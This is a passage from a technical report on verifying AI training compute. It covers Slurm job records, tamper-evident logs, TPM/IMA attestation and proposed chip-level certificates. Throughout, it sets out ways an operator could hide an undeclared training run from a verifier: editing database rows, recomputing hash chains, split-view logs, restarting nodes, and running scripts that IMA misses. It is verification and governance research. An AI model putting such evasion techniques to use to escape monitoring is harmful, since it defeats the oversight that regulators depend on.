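| Rented machines outside the customer's scheduler | customer | provider's bill in machine-hours |

Anyone with root access can change most of the traces on a node, and the owner keeps the purchase and repair records. Apart from the provider's bill, an outsider's best chance of detecting work that starts without the scheduler is to measure something all of it needs, such as electricity.

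### Controls on staff

Operators already try to stop their own staff from misusing clusters, and some of their methods would make a job log more complete. The simplest is to give fewer people standing privileges, which an account holds all the time and not just for a particular task. Guo and colleagues' 2025 draft NIST guide says that administrators with root access should not, "by policy", run ordinary user workloads on the compute nodes, and should have separate accounts for that work. Administrators may also submit maintenance work through the scheduler, which would give even root's routine tasks a job record. But a rule set "by policy" depends on staff obeying it, since nothing in the software enforces it. NIST published the final version of the guide in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

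The draft's advice on logging suits a Verifier less well, because it gives the highest priority to the management servers and the lowest to the compute nodes, where a stray training program runs. The draft uses this order partly because heavy logging can slow a cluster down. The order makes sense for a site that fears intruders, who could do the most harm from the management servers.

Two practices in the 2024 NIST guide by Guo and colleagues would help more. One is a regular check that compares each node's settings with a central database and corrects any differences. If somebody removed the login rule from one node, such a check could restore it. They also suggest restarting nodes between jobs, mainly so that one user's data doesn't leak to the next. A restart would also have ended the session that outlived Ratnasamy's job.

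Google goes further and restricts which code may run. When it introduced Binary Authorization for Borg to the public, Google (2019) described its systems' shift from trusting a job's identity to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code, which nobody could modify without approval. Trusting the identity had meant trusting every employee who could act under it.

An engineer other than the author has to approve most code before it enters Google's central repository. A locked-down system then builds the program and signs a certificate listing the sources it used. When someone submits the program as a job, Borg checks the certificate against the policy for that service and starts the job only if it complies, even if the submitter is otherwise authorized. By default, the settings supplied with the job also need review. Google checks running jobs again at least once a day, and its default policy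 keeps the readable source code for at least 18 months. These records would be far more useful to an inspector than a job name like "run7", because the inspector could trace each job to its source code.

Borg also gives each approved job a cryptographic credential, which the job uses to prove its identity to other services. A program started by hand would have no credential, so it couldn't use one to fetch protected data. A training cluster could similarly release training data only to approved jobs. Ordinary research clusters are usually much more open. According to Guo and colleagues, most of their file systems rely on each node's operating system to enforce access, so a rogue machine that connects can control all the data.

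But Google's rules have exceptions. As of May 2024, Google used "alternative controls" for machine-learning code that developers change repeatedly, because human review before each run didn't suit that kind of work. This exception is important here because much of the work on a training cluster involves such code. Services without access to sensitive data can also have looser rules, or none. In an emergency, staff can override the check, but they have to give a justification. The system then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service.

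Google designed these controls to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data without authorization. But an owner who decides to cheat can tell one engineer to write the code, another to approve it, and the security team to ignore the notice. If somebody objects, the owner can change the policy or move the work to machines where it doesn't apply. NIST's guides have a similar limit. They help an organization protect its systems from intruders and disloyal staff, but the organization decides which rules to adopt.

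The controls still make cheating harder for a Prover who wants to appear compliant, because more people have to take part and any of them might talk. But many of them may not realize they are helping to hide anything. A reviewer who approves a training program may not know what the company will later declare to a regulator, and an administrator who takes 200 nodes out of service may believe the nodes are for a hardware test.

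An owner could involve the Verifier in the controls, for example by sending it a copy of every override notice. The Verifier would then learn when staff bypassed the rules on a machine that enforces them, but it would still have to take the owner's word that every machine enforces them.

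## Making the records tamper-evident

Someone can run a job through Slurm normally and change its record afterwards. That would break the integrity premise, which requires the records to stay unaltered.

In Slurm's default setup, changing a record is easy. In its instructions, SchedMD tells the administrator to give Slurm's database user every privilege on the accounting database, where each job is a row. That user's name and password are in a configuration file on the machine that runs slurmdbd. Anyone who can read the file can log in as Slurm and use a single command to delete ana's job 70412 or change its recorded GPU count from 128 to eight. Afterwards the table looks as if Slurm had written it that way. The database software can keep a separate log of changes, but the same administrator can delete that log.

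SchedMD recommends a tool that authenticates messages sent to slurmdbd. This stops outsiders from submitting false records, but it does not prevent anyone from editing existing rows.

No software can stop a disk's owner from changing its contents, so the realistic aim is tamper-evidence, which means other people can detect changes afterwards.

### Hash chains

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, such as 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

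A hash chain links records in order. To add a record, the program joins it to the previous record's hash and hashes the two together:

hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, record *n*)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If somebody changes the end time of ana's job, the hash recomputed from that record no longer matches the stored one. If somebody deletes the record, the mismatch appears at job 70413, whose hash depended on ana's.

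*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed edits and deletions everywhere except at the last event, because no later hash depends on that one. For the same reason, an operator could delete the newest hundred records and the shorter chain would still pass verification.

A more serious weakness is that anyone can calculate a hash. In a log that began with job 1 and now holds a million records, an operator who deletes ana's record can recalculate the 929,588 hashes after it in a few seconds on an ordinary computer, and the new chain will have no mismatches. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a hash-chained record for auditors, states that its chain alone does not protect against this kind of recalculation by someone who controls the storage.

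### Keys that the machine erases

A forger can't recalculate the chain if the calculation needs a secret that no longer exists. This is the idea behind a method that Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described in the late 1990s. They had in mind a machine that is honest at first but that an intruder might take over, and they mention Stoll's printer as an earlier answer to the same problem. Their method works as follows:

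1. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a secret starting key.
2. When the machine writes an entry, it uses the current key to calculate a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The tag covers the latest hash in the chain, and so all the entries up to that point.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but can't work out the earlier keys from it because hashing works in only one direction. He can delete old entries, but he can't replace them with false ones that carry valid tags, a property called forward integrity. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and detect the tampering.

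The method doesn't protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Evidence of the break-in must therefore be secured between the intruder's first traces and the moment he gains full control, which on Linux can be a very short time. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that tags records inside the operating system's kernel as they arise. Nitro logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, so it could also pick up programs that somebody started by hand. But system calls produce an enormous volume of records. In seven stress tests, the earlier system QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 percent of its log data, while Nitro never lost much more than 2 percent.

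Forward integrity helps an honest AI company that worries about intruders or a rogue administrator, but it gives almost no assurance to a Verifier who distrusts the company. The company controls the machine before the first log entry, so it can keep a copy of the starting key and later forge the whole log, unless the key is kept in hardware that the company can't open.

### Merkle trees

A Verifier can detect later changes to the log by keeping a value computed from all of it. With a hash chain, the latest hash is enough. If the operator rewrites any earlier record, the recalculated chain ends in a different hash from the one the Verifier holds.

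Checking a single record against that hash is laborious, because the Verifier needs everything in the chain between the record and the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the cost at about 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. They got it down to about 3 kilobytes with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four jobs, the tree looks like this:

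| Hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | the records of jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| AB | A and B |
| CD | C and D |
| Root | AB and CD |

The Verifier holds the root. To give an inclusion proof for job 3, the operator supplies its record together with D and AB. The Verifier hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, the record was in the log when the operator calculated that root.

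In a log of four records, the proof needs two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Doubling a single record twenty times gives 1,048,576 records, so the proof for a log of 1,000,000 job records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four jobs to eight. The new root combines the old root with a single hash, EFGH, that covers the four new jobs. The operator supplies EFGH, and the Verifier combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. They match only if the first four records are unchanged. For less convenient sizes the proof is longer, but in Crosby and Wallach's design it takes at most 40 hashes for a million records.

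Suppose the operator deletes ana's job from the log of a million records. If the operator leaves an empty place in the tree, the hash at that place changes, and so do the 20 above it, including the root. If the operator closes the gap instead, all 929,588 later records move up one place and most of the tree changes. In both cases the operator can no longer produce a consistency proof from the root that the Verifier holds. If the Verifier has one root for each day, it can also find the day of the earliest altered record. Here that day is 2 March, because the roots from before then still agree with the altered log and those from 2 March onward don't.

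An operator could also keep the hash of ana's record but claim to have lost the record itself. The tree would be unchanged, so every consistency proof would succeed. A hundred random inclusion proofs would probably miss the deletion too, since they have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one particular record out of a million. A Verifier should therefore ask for all the records and recalculate the root, which is quick for a job log of this size. The short proofs are more useful when the operator wants to keep most of its records confidential.

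Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for job records. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware calculated the digital signatures. At the slower rate, it could log a million job records in under ten minutes. Sandia's cluster would take 45 years to produce that many at its busiest pace of 60 jobs a day.

### From web certificates to job records

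The best-known deployed system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. It publishes the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine, so that website owners can notice certificates issued to impostors. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates, and similar logs cover encryption keys and software packages for the Go programming language. For ordinary system logs, the internet standard RFC 5848 defines signed messages and a way to detect any that go missing in transit. But the standard doesn't specify which events must produce a message, as *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out.

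SchedMD's accounting documentation describes nothing similar for Slurm's records, so an operator would have to add it. This is awkward because Slurm's rows change after they are created. Ana's row has no end time until her job finishes, and a repair of runaway jobs can overwrite times later. A tamper-evident log would have to store the start, the end and any correction as separate entries. Inspectors could then see the original entry beside the correction, even if a repair reduced her usage to zero.

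The log also has to allow for routine deletion by age, which would otherwise look like tampering. Crosby and Wallach describe "safe deletion", in which the operator agrees on a rule beforehand, such as an age limit, and keeps enough of the tree to prove that every deleted record met it. In one trial they kept only the events from a single host, about 2 percent of a log of four million events, and generated the reduced tree in 14 seconds. Before a stretch of the log is deleted, the Verifier has to finish any checks that use roots from it, because the operator can't produce those proofs afterwards.

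### Who holds the root

An operator who keeps the only copy of the root can replace it along with the records, so someone else has to hold a copy, just as Stoll needed printouts that the intruder couldn't reach. The operator can send each root to the Verifier, have a public service timestamp it, or publish it in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggest.

A root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the jobs, so a company can hand it over without disclosing its research. The operator should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, a Verifier who receives a record's hash in a later proof might guess the record's contents and test the guess by hashing it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar arrangement for recordings of network traffic, in which the Verifier gets signed hashes and the Prover keeps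 the readable data. The Verifier can later demand that the Prover submit randomly chosen parts of that data for examination in a secure environment.

A regulator also has to request proofs against the roots, because only storing them achieves little. Crosby and Wallach note that if an operator knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it is free to tamper with the records under it.

The operator could show different versions of the log to different readers. One government might receive roots for a log that includes ana's job, and another might receive roots for a log without it. Each version would pass every consistency proof. *Fortress* (2026) calls this a split-view attack. The two governments can expose it by comparing roots. They can also agree to accept a root only after independent witnesses have signed it, a defence that *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) adapts to hardware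 benchmarks.

Operators can also act as witnesses for each other. In a variant by Schneier and Kelsey, machines regularly enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that nobody can rewrite one log without contradicting the others. This would work best between competing companies, because a company that cross-linked only its own clusters could rewrite all their logs together.

### When the operator commits

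When the Verifier receives a root, the operator is committed to the records under it. Until then, the operator can rewrite them freely. If it sends a root once a month, it can delete a job on the 30th, calculate the root on the 31st, and give the Verifier a consistent log that omits the job.

Ana's job started at 08:15 on 2 March and ended at 20:15 the next day. The time the operator has to remove its start entry depends on the schedule:

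| Operator sends a root | Time left to remove the start entry |
|---|---|
| at the end of each month | nearly 30 days |
| every midnight | under 16 hours |
| every hour | 45 minutes |
| before each job starts | none |

With a root every midnight, the operator has to commit to the start of ana's job while the job is still running. The nightly roots also limit how the operator can falsify the end time. It couldn't claim later that the job had finished at nine on the first evening, because the log would then have contained an end entry by midnight.

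Early commitment matters because operators may not know when they run a job that they will later want to hide it. In the earlier example, a developer's three training stages together exceeded the threshold, but the developer may not have planned the third when it ran the first. Without commitments, it could wait until the total became a problem and then delete the records of whichever stage was easiest to hide. With daily roots, the first two stages are already on record, so it can hide only the third, and only by keeping it out of the log from the day it starts. The same applies to a company that learns of a new rule or an investigation after its jobs have run.

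Schneier and Kelsey have the system's designer set the interval according to how often break-ins are expected. But an operator could cheat at any time, so a shorter interval is always better for a Verifier. Even one root every minute adds up to only about 17 megabytes a year.

When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it immediately issues a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. If Slurm did the same, ana would receive a signed receipt when her job started. If her record didn't appear in the log by the deadline, the receipt would prove that the operator had broken its promise. But ana would hold this evidence, and she might not want to use it against her employer.

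A crash can also erase entries that haven't yet been written to disk. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied a service that decides whether AI agents may take certain actions and records each decision in a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database. In one configuration, the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Over five runs with a deliberate crash, the database lost the records of seven decisions after the service had sent them out, and every chain still passed its check. When the database wrote each record to disk before confirming it, the same crash lost no records.

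The service doesn't answer if it can't store a record, much as Los Alamos wanted Slurm to stop rather than lose one. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, Shaw found no delivered decision without a record. Some recorded decisions never reached the client, so a job log built this way might include a job that didn't run. A Verifier looking for hidden work would much prefer that error to a job missing from the log. Recording decisions this way slowed the service, and one customer's chain managed a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. The slowdown would hardly matter for a training cluster that starts a few dozen jobs a day.

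### Gaps in the job numbers

Deleting a row leaves a gap in Slurm's job numbers, just as losing a record does, so the numbers provide a cruder form of tamper-evidence without cryptography.

Some gaps are innocent, and most of these have a recognizable shape:

| Innocent cause | What the inspector sees | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit on records | all numbers below a certain point missing | the limit and the archive |
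| Database failure | a run of neighbouring numbers missing | the controller's log and any second job log |
| Job array | numbers missing from an ordinary printout only | a printout of raw job numbers |
| Counter restarted | numbers that jump back and repeat | the controller's log and settings |

A job array is a set of similar jobs that a user submits with one command. Slurm gives each job its own number but normally displays the jobs as parts of the array, such as 70413_1 and 70413_2. The inspector has to request the "JobIDRaw" field to see the underlying numbers.

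Restarting the job number counter can hide a record without deleting it, because two different jobs may then have the same number. When an inspector looks up a job by its number, `sacct` returns only the most recent one unless the inspector also asks for duplicates. In the default configuration, the counter restarts automatically after 67,108,863, which few clusters will reach, but an administrator can restart it at any time.

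An isolated missing job number in the middle of a normal day fits none of these causes well. The missing job might have run for ten seconds on one GPU or for 36 hours on 128, but it can't have used nodes that the surviving records show Slurm had assigned to other jobs at the time.

The operator could hide the gap in the job numbers by inserting an invented record for job 70412, such as a two-minute test that failed. An inspector would have no reason to pick it out from thousands of similar real records. The operator could instead lower every later job number by one, but this is riskier because the true numbers also appear in the controller's log and, by default, in the names of the files where users' programs write their output.

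Job numbers and Merkle roots work better together. Once the Verifier holds the midnight root, the operator can't fill an earlier gap or renumber the jobs without creating a mismatch with the root. A Merkle log would help even more on Kubernetes, where pod names aren't necessarily sequential, because it gives every entry a fixed position.

### Work that the log never received

All these methods protect entries that have reached the log, but they can't show that every workload produced an entry. Suppose two clusters run the same declared jobs, but the owner of one also starts a secret training run over SSH on 200 nodes that sit idle in the other. Both clusters could produce the same scheduler log, and it would pass the same tamper checks.

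1. The secret run sends nothing to the log, so both logs contain the same entries in the same order.
2. The operator calculates every hash, root and proof from the entries alone. These are therefore identical for East and West, as are the roots that the Verifier holds.
3. Any test that uses only the log, its proofs and the Verifier's roots receives the same input from both clusters, so it gives the same answer for both.
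4. If the test accepts West, which is honest, it also accepts East. If it rejects East, it also rejects West.

Any such test that can confirm a cluster ran nothing undeclared will therefore sometimes be wrong. Stronger hash functions, more frequent roots and more witnesses don't help, because they don't change the first step.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a more general version, in which a test may also return "undecidable". If the audited party can leave out a violation without changing any independent record, a test that is never wrong can never confirm compliance. It can still find a violation, since one reliable record of a forbidden act is enough.

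The proof stops working when the Verifier has a record that the operator doesn't write. For example, an electricity meter would give different readings for East and West even though their logs were identical. *Hearsay* (2026) compares these two kinds of record for AI agents: the logs that an agent's controlling software keeps about itself, and a separate ledger of every request to the underlying model and every reply. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the separate ledger exposed all 28.

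## Evidence recorded by the machines themselves

A training run started over SSH isn't recorded in the scheduler's log, but it still has to load programs onto the nodes and use their GPUs. The machines can record this activity no matter who started the run. An administrator can erase some of these records as easily as a row in Slurm's database, but the operator would have to defeat a security chip to falsify others.

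### Counters in the GPU driver

Programs use a GPU through its driver, which is software that runs on the node. Nvidia's *Accounting Statistics* describes a mode in which the driver keeps an entry for each process (a running program) that uses the GPU, including how long it ran and how busy it kept the chip. A program started by hand gets an entry, just as ana's job does. An inspector could compare the entries with the jobs that Slurm placed on the node and ask about any process that doesn't belong to one of those jobs.

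Nvidia's accounting mode is off by default and turns off whenever the driver unloads. Root can clear the entries for finished processes, or erase all entries by turning the mode off. The driver also keeps entries for only a fixed number of processes and overwrites the oldest with new ones, so root could erase an unwanted entry by starting many trivial programs. Nvidia states that the mode doesn't slow the GPU down, so an honest operator has little reason to leave it off. But the entries are of lasting use only if something copies them to another machine before they disappear.

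Nvidia also offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A program on each node streams readings such as utilization, power and temperature to Nvidia's cloud, so the operator doesn't hold the only copy. Nvidia says it works with any scheduler. However, when Nvidia announced the software, it said that customers would opt in and install it themselves. An operator can leave it off some nodes, and anyone with root access can replace it with a version that falsely reports that GPUs are idle. Genuine readings would show that a GPU was busy, but not what it was working on, and utilization is only a rough guide to how much computation it did.

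The H100 has on-chip counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between GPUs. Regulators could use these without waiting for new hardware, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them as the weakest form of on-chip metering against an adversary. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device.

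A purpose-built meter would be harder to falsify. One proposal that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of authorized computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have such a meter.

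Driver accounting and fleet monitoring exist today and are good at catching an ordinary user who has bypassed the queue. But a Verifier who relies on them has to trust software that root controls.

### Measured boot and IMA

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own signing key and a set of registers. Software can only "extend" a register, which means adding a measurement to a hash chain like those in the previous section, and can't set it to a value of its choice. The register holds the chain's latest hash, so the hash is stored in the chip instead of on the operator's disk.

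Measured boot uses the registers while the machine is starting. Each piece of startup software hashes the next one and extends a register before handing over control. The firmware measures the boot loader, for example, and the boot loader measures the Linux kernel. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) then continues the process for as long as the machine runs. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it works as follows:

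1. When a program or another file is first used, IMA checks whether its policy covers that file.
2. If so, IMA hashes the contents and adds an entry with the hash and the file name to a list.
3. It extends a TPM register, normally number 10, with a hash of the entry.

The list begins with a hash of the registers from startup, which ties it to the kernel and firmware that the machine booted.

To check a node, the Verifier sends it a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register's current value, and the node returns the signed statement, called a quote, along with the list. The Verifier starts from zero and repeats the extend calculation for every entry in the list. If the result equals the value in the quote, the list is genuine, and the Verifier can compare the hashes in it with those of known programs.

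Suppose an administrator logs in to a node as root and starts a program called train2. The administrator can delete train2's entry from the list, but the TPM register already depends on that entry, so the value the Verifier calculates from the shortened list won't match the register. The TPM doesn't let root set the register to a matching value.

IMA adds each entry to the list before it extends the register. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, the list can therefore contain a few entries that the register doesn't yet reflect when a quote is taken, but it never lacks any that the register does. The Verifier stops calculating when its result matches the quoted value and leaves the extra entries for the next check. A sensible policy produces about 5,000 entries at startup and perhaps 100,000 over time, but the Verifier needs to check only the new ones each time.

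Linux lets root delete measurement entries from the kernel's memory to save space. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* explains that this doesn't weaken the check, because to pass it the operator has to save the entries elsewhere and later present them as if they had never been moved.

Restarting the machine clears the register and the list. Root could run train2 all night, restart the node at six and present a clean list at seven. The quote includes a count of restarts, so the Verifier would know that the node had restarted, but not what ran before that. The Verifier therefore needs a quote shortly before every restart. Without one, it has to treat the time since the last quote as unexplained. A node that is supposedly down for repairs sends no quotes, so IMA can't show whether it was idle.

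Some mismatches occur innocently, for example when Linux starts a new kernel without resetting the hardware. The register then keeps its value, so the Verifier needs the lists from both before and after the switch. Measurements can be lost during the switch, according to the IMA documentation.

### What IMA misses

The proof in the previous section depended on a secret run that left both clusters with identical records. If the secret run on 200 nodes uses an undeclared program, IMA adds an entry on each node, and the records differ. But if the run uses the same software as the declared jobs, the records may still be identical.

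By default, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) doesn't measure a file again if its hash is already on the list. After a user's job has run a program once, root can run the same program repeatedly without adding an entry. The entries also have no start or end times, so they can't replace the scheduler's record of how long a job ran.

A more serious gap concerns Python, the language of most AI training code. Python scripts are text files that another program, the interpreter, reads and runs. If ana types the name of her script as a command, IMA checks the script. If she types "python" followed by the name, which is at least as common, IMA's usual checks on programs cover only the interpreter. These checks also miss imported code and commands typed directly into the interpreter, according to *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a proposal on Python's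 discussion forum. So the list for a secret training run could look the same as the list for a harmless data-cleaning script.

Linux 6.14 introduced a way for an interpreter to request a kernel check of a script before running it, and a kernel patch archived by Openwall (2024) lets IMA measure the script at that point, but only if the interpreter requests the check. A Python developer who replied to the forum proposal thought the change was unlikely and said the project lacked the staff to promise that such checks would be complete. An operator could instead configure IMA to measure every file that users read. That would include scripts, but IMA might also have to hash terabytes of training data.

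IMA also doesn't detect changes to a program in memory after it has loaded. It measures files, but AI software often generates GPU programs while running and sends them straight to the driver, so the list may contain nothing about the calculations the GPU performed.

TPMs and IMA are available now. The Verifier has to trust the TPM, the firmware that takes the first measurement, and the Linux kernel. It also has to check the IMA policy, because IMA does not measure files that the policy leaves out. Under these conditions, IMA is good evidence that a node has loaded only familiar programs, but poor evidence of what those programs did.

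### Attestation by the accelerator

Accelerators can also sign statements about themselves, which is called attestation. Nvidia's GPUs do this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that let a cloud customer use rented machines without exposing its data to the provider. The customer works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor signs a measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine starts, and the GPU supplies its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that the GPU signs its report with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip.

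The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the programs that customers run on it. Fleet Intelligence checks these reports daily on Blackwell and newer GPUs, but a GPU with genuine firmware would pass even if it had been used all day for a secret training run.

Developers can build more detailed records on top of attestation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on this by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY's approach, the hardware keys sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine and a temporary key, which then signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that a particular run used particular code and data, which would be much more informative about ana's job than the name "run7".

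The method does much less to show that there were no other runs. Petrie and Aarne note that it makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from using different software that produces no records. Confidential mode can also be turned off, and Gu and colleagues found that a change to the setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. A company could train with every record signed on Monday, turn the mode off for other runs on Tuesday, and hand over only Monday's records.

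The technology is also designed for a different threat, since it protects a customer from the owner of the machines. The customer's virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU. A company that trains on its own cluster is both customer and owner, so the Verifier can't rely on either side to be honest.

### Certificates that nobody can withhold

Baker and colleagues propose to close this gap by having the chips issue a certificate for every workload. Their scheme relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running firmware or an operating system without an approved signature. If the approved software is always present, it can require anyone loading work onto the cluster to declare whether the work is training or inference, and where in memory the model and data are. The software would check this declaration against the code and the activity on the chip, and sign the result.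 Checking only what entered and left the cluster would not be enough, because a Prover might disguise a trained model as harmless-looking output.

A run that somebody started over SSH would get a certificate too, since the chips would issue it however the work began. The Prover could still try to delete the certificate or keep it back. Baker and colleagues list four ways to prevent this, which the Verifier could combine:

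- Each chip stores a count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 12 and the Verifier has received 11, one is missing. This works like Slurm's job numbers, except that an administrator can't reset the counter.
- The chips keep the certificates in memory and stay switched on. They also record the time since they last started, so the Prover can't hide a power cut that erased the memory.
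- Each certificate includes the amount of computing behind it. If the Verifier knows the cluster's total from another source, the Prover has to produce every certificate to account for it.
- The chips regularly send out their certificates and limit their own performance unless the Verifier confirms receipt.

All four fail if the Prover can run the chips for a while without the approved software. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes the option to turn secure boot off, or a counter of the clock cycles the chip runs without approved software. The Prover might also connect ordinary chips to the certified ones and do the secret work there. To prevent this, the certified chips could require proof that a connected chip runs the same software before exchanging data with it.

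A Verifier would have to trust the accelerator's secure boot, its signing key and the approved software. Secure boot and a limited open-source tool for certifying individual training runs already exist, but there is not yet software that would make the certificates comprehensive. Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems.

### Receipts from a separate processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a related design in which a second chip, the guarantee processor, does the recording instead of the accelerator. Each accelerator shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which issues signed receipts showing what data the accelerator processed and how. The guarantee processor can be small and its design public, so outsiders could examine it far more thoroughly than an accelerator. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most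 robust, all data and instructions have to pass through it to reach the accelerator.

When one accelerator sends an intermediate result to another, it attaches a receipt listing the operations that produced that result. The receipt has to keep a separate figure for each device so that operations aren't counted twice. Suppose device A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the receipt had only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With separate figures, A can leave out its own 2,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a receipt would take up about 30 megabytes for a million devices.

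At the end, the guarantee processors can combine the receipts into a short statement, such as that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing anything else about the model. They can also confirm that a chip was idle or offline. This would address the problem of broken nodes in both the job log and IMA, because the operator would need a signed record that those nodes had done no work.

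A developer might try to split a large run in two and feed the first half's results into the second as "training data". Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a waiting period before the cluster could use it. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP and the waiting period were three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP by repeated restarts would take about 30 months.

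Here the Verifier has to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that made them. A prototype based on power measurements exists, but the full system doesn't. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that once a manufacturer started work on a version built into accelerators, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. They suggest replacing the network card as a faster route, because it already handles the traffic between nodes and other companies can make it.

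### The case against relying on current chips

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security features. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology in 2024. Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are hard to persuade to give up speed for security.

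Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but fixing a flaw in the hardware itself usually means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The chips also sit in the Prover's building, and the Verifier may distrust the company that designed them, especially if it is in the Prover's country.

Research on confidential computing from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 and found that its confidential computing system is complex and its inner workings mostly secret, which makes its security hard to judge from outside. They reported their findings to Nvidia. They also cite a series of flaws, some published in 2025 and 2026, in the AMD and Intel processors that Nvidia's system depends on. The system isn't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, but a Prover who owns the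 machine has all the time and access it needs to attempt them.

The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory and the direct links between GPUs, both of which the H100 leaves unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that users of a Blackwell B300 system could not yet get signed evidence of the software that manages the links between GPUs, or of how it routes traffic. The missing evidence matters to a Verifier who wants to know which GPUs worked together on a run.

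Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may be secure enough, and note that some products have improved. For example, public methods for breaking the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated in years. Their main objection applies to any accelerator that has to check itself, because its designers must weigh every security improvement against speed and release date. They therefore also propose separate devices, such as sensors outside the chip.

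### Where weaker evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne agree that records based on today's confidential computing would probably not withstand a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access. But they think such records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. Ansari similarly recommends existing counters for regulating cooperative cloud providers in the near term. Ansari also argues that the goal should be tamper-evidence even for treaties, as it is in nuclear inspections, because no hardware is completely tamper-proof.

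The case for machine-recorded evidence is strongest when insiders act without the company's approval. An administrator with root access can delete a row from Slurm's database but can't overwrite a TPM register. If the company collects TPM quotes and GPU readings on a server that its cluster administrators can't reach, an administrator who wants to hide an unfamiliar program has to compromise the TPM or stop the quotes, and missing quotes would raise an alarm. A lone employee is unlikely to have the skill or equipment to compromise the TPM.

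An owner can tell staff to ignore the alarm, so the quotes must also go to the Verifier. The owner could then look for a software flaw that works on every node at once, which makes published vulnerabilities very important. If the owner has to open the machines instead, the effort and the risk of being caught both grow with the size of the secret run. If the owner tampers with 200 nodes in a cluster of 1,250, an inspector who picks 20 nodes at random has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them, but must still recognize the tampering.

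## Why one job is not one workload

Suppose Slurm has recorded every job on a cluster and nobody has altered the records. The Verifier then has a complete list of jobs, but it needs a list of workloads. The description premise holds only if the Verifier can derive the list of workloads from the list of jobs.

Misleading job names, such as joan's "bio", are one obstacle. Even with accurate names, jobs and workloads wouldn't correspond one to one, because a job is whatever somebody submitted in one go. It can contain many workloads, or only part of a workload that takes dozens of jobs.

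### Several workloads in one job

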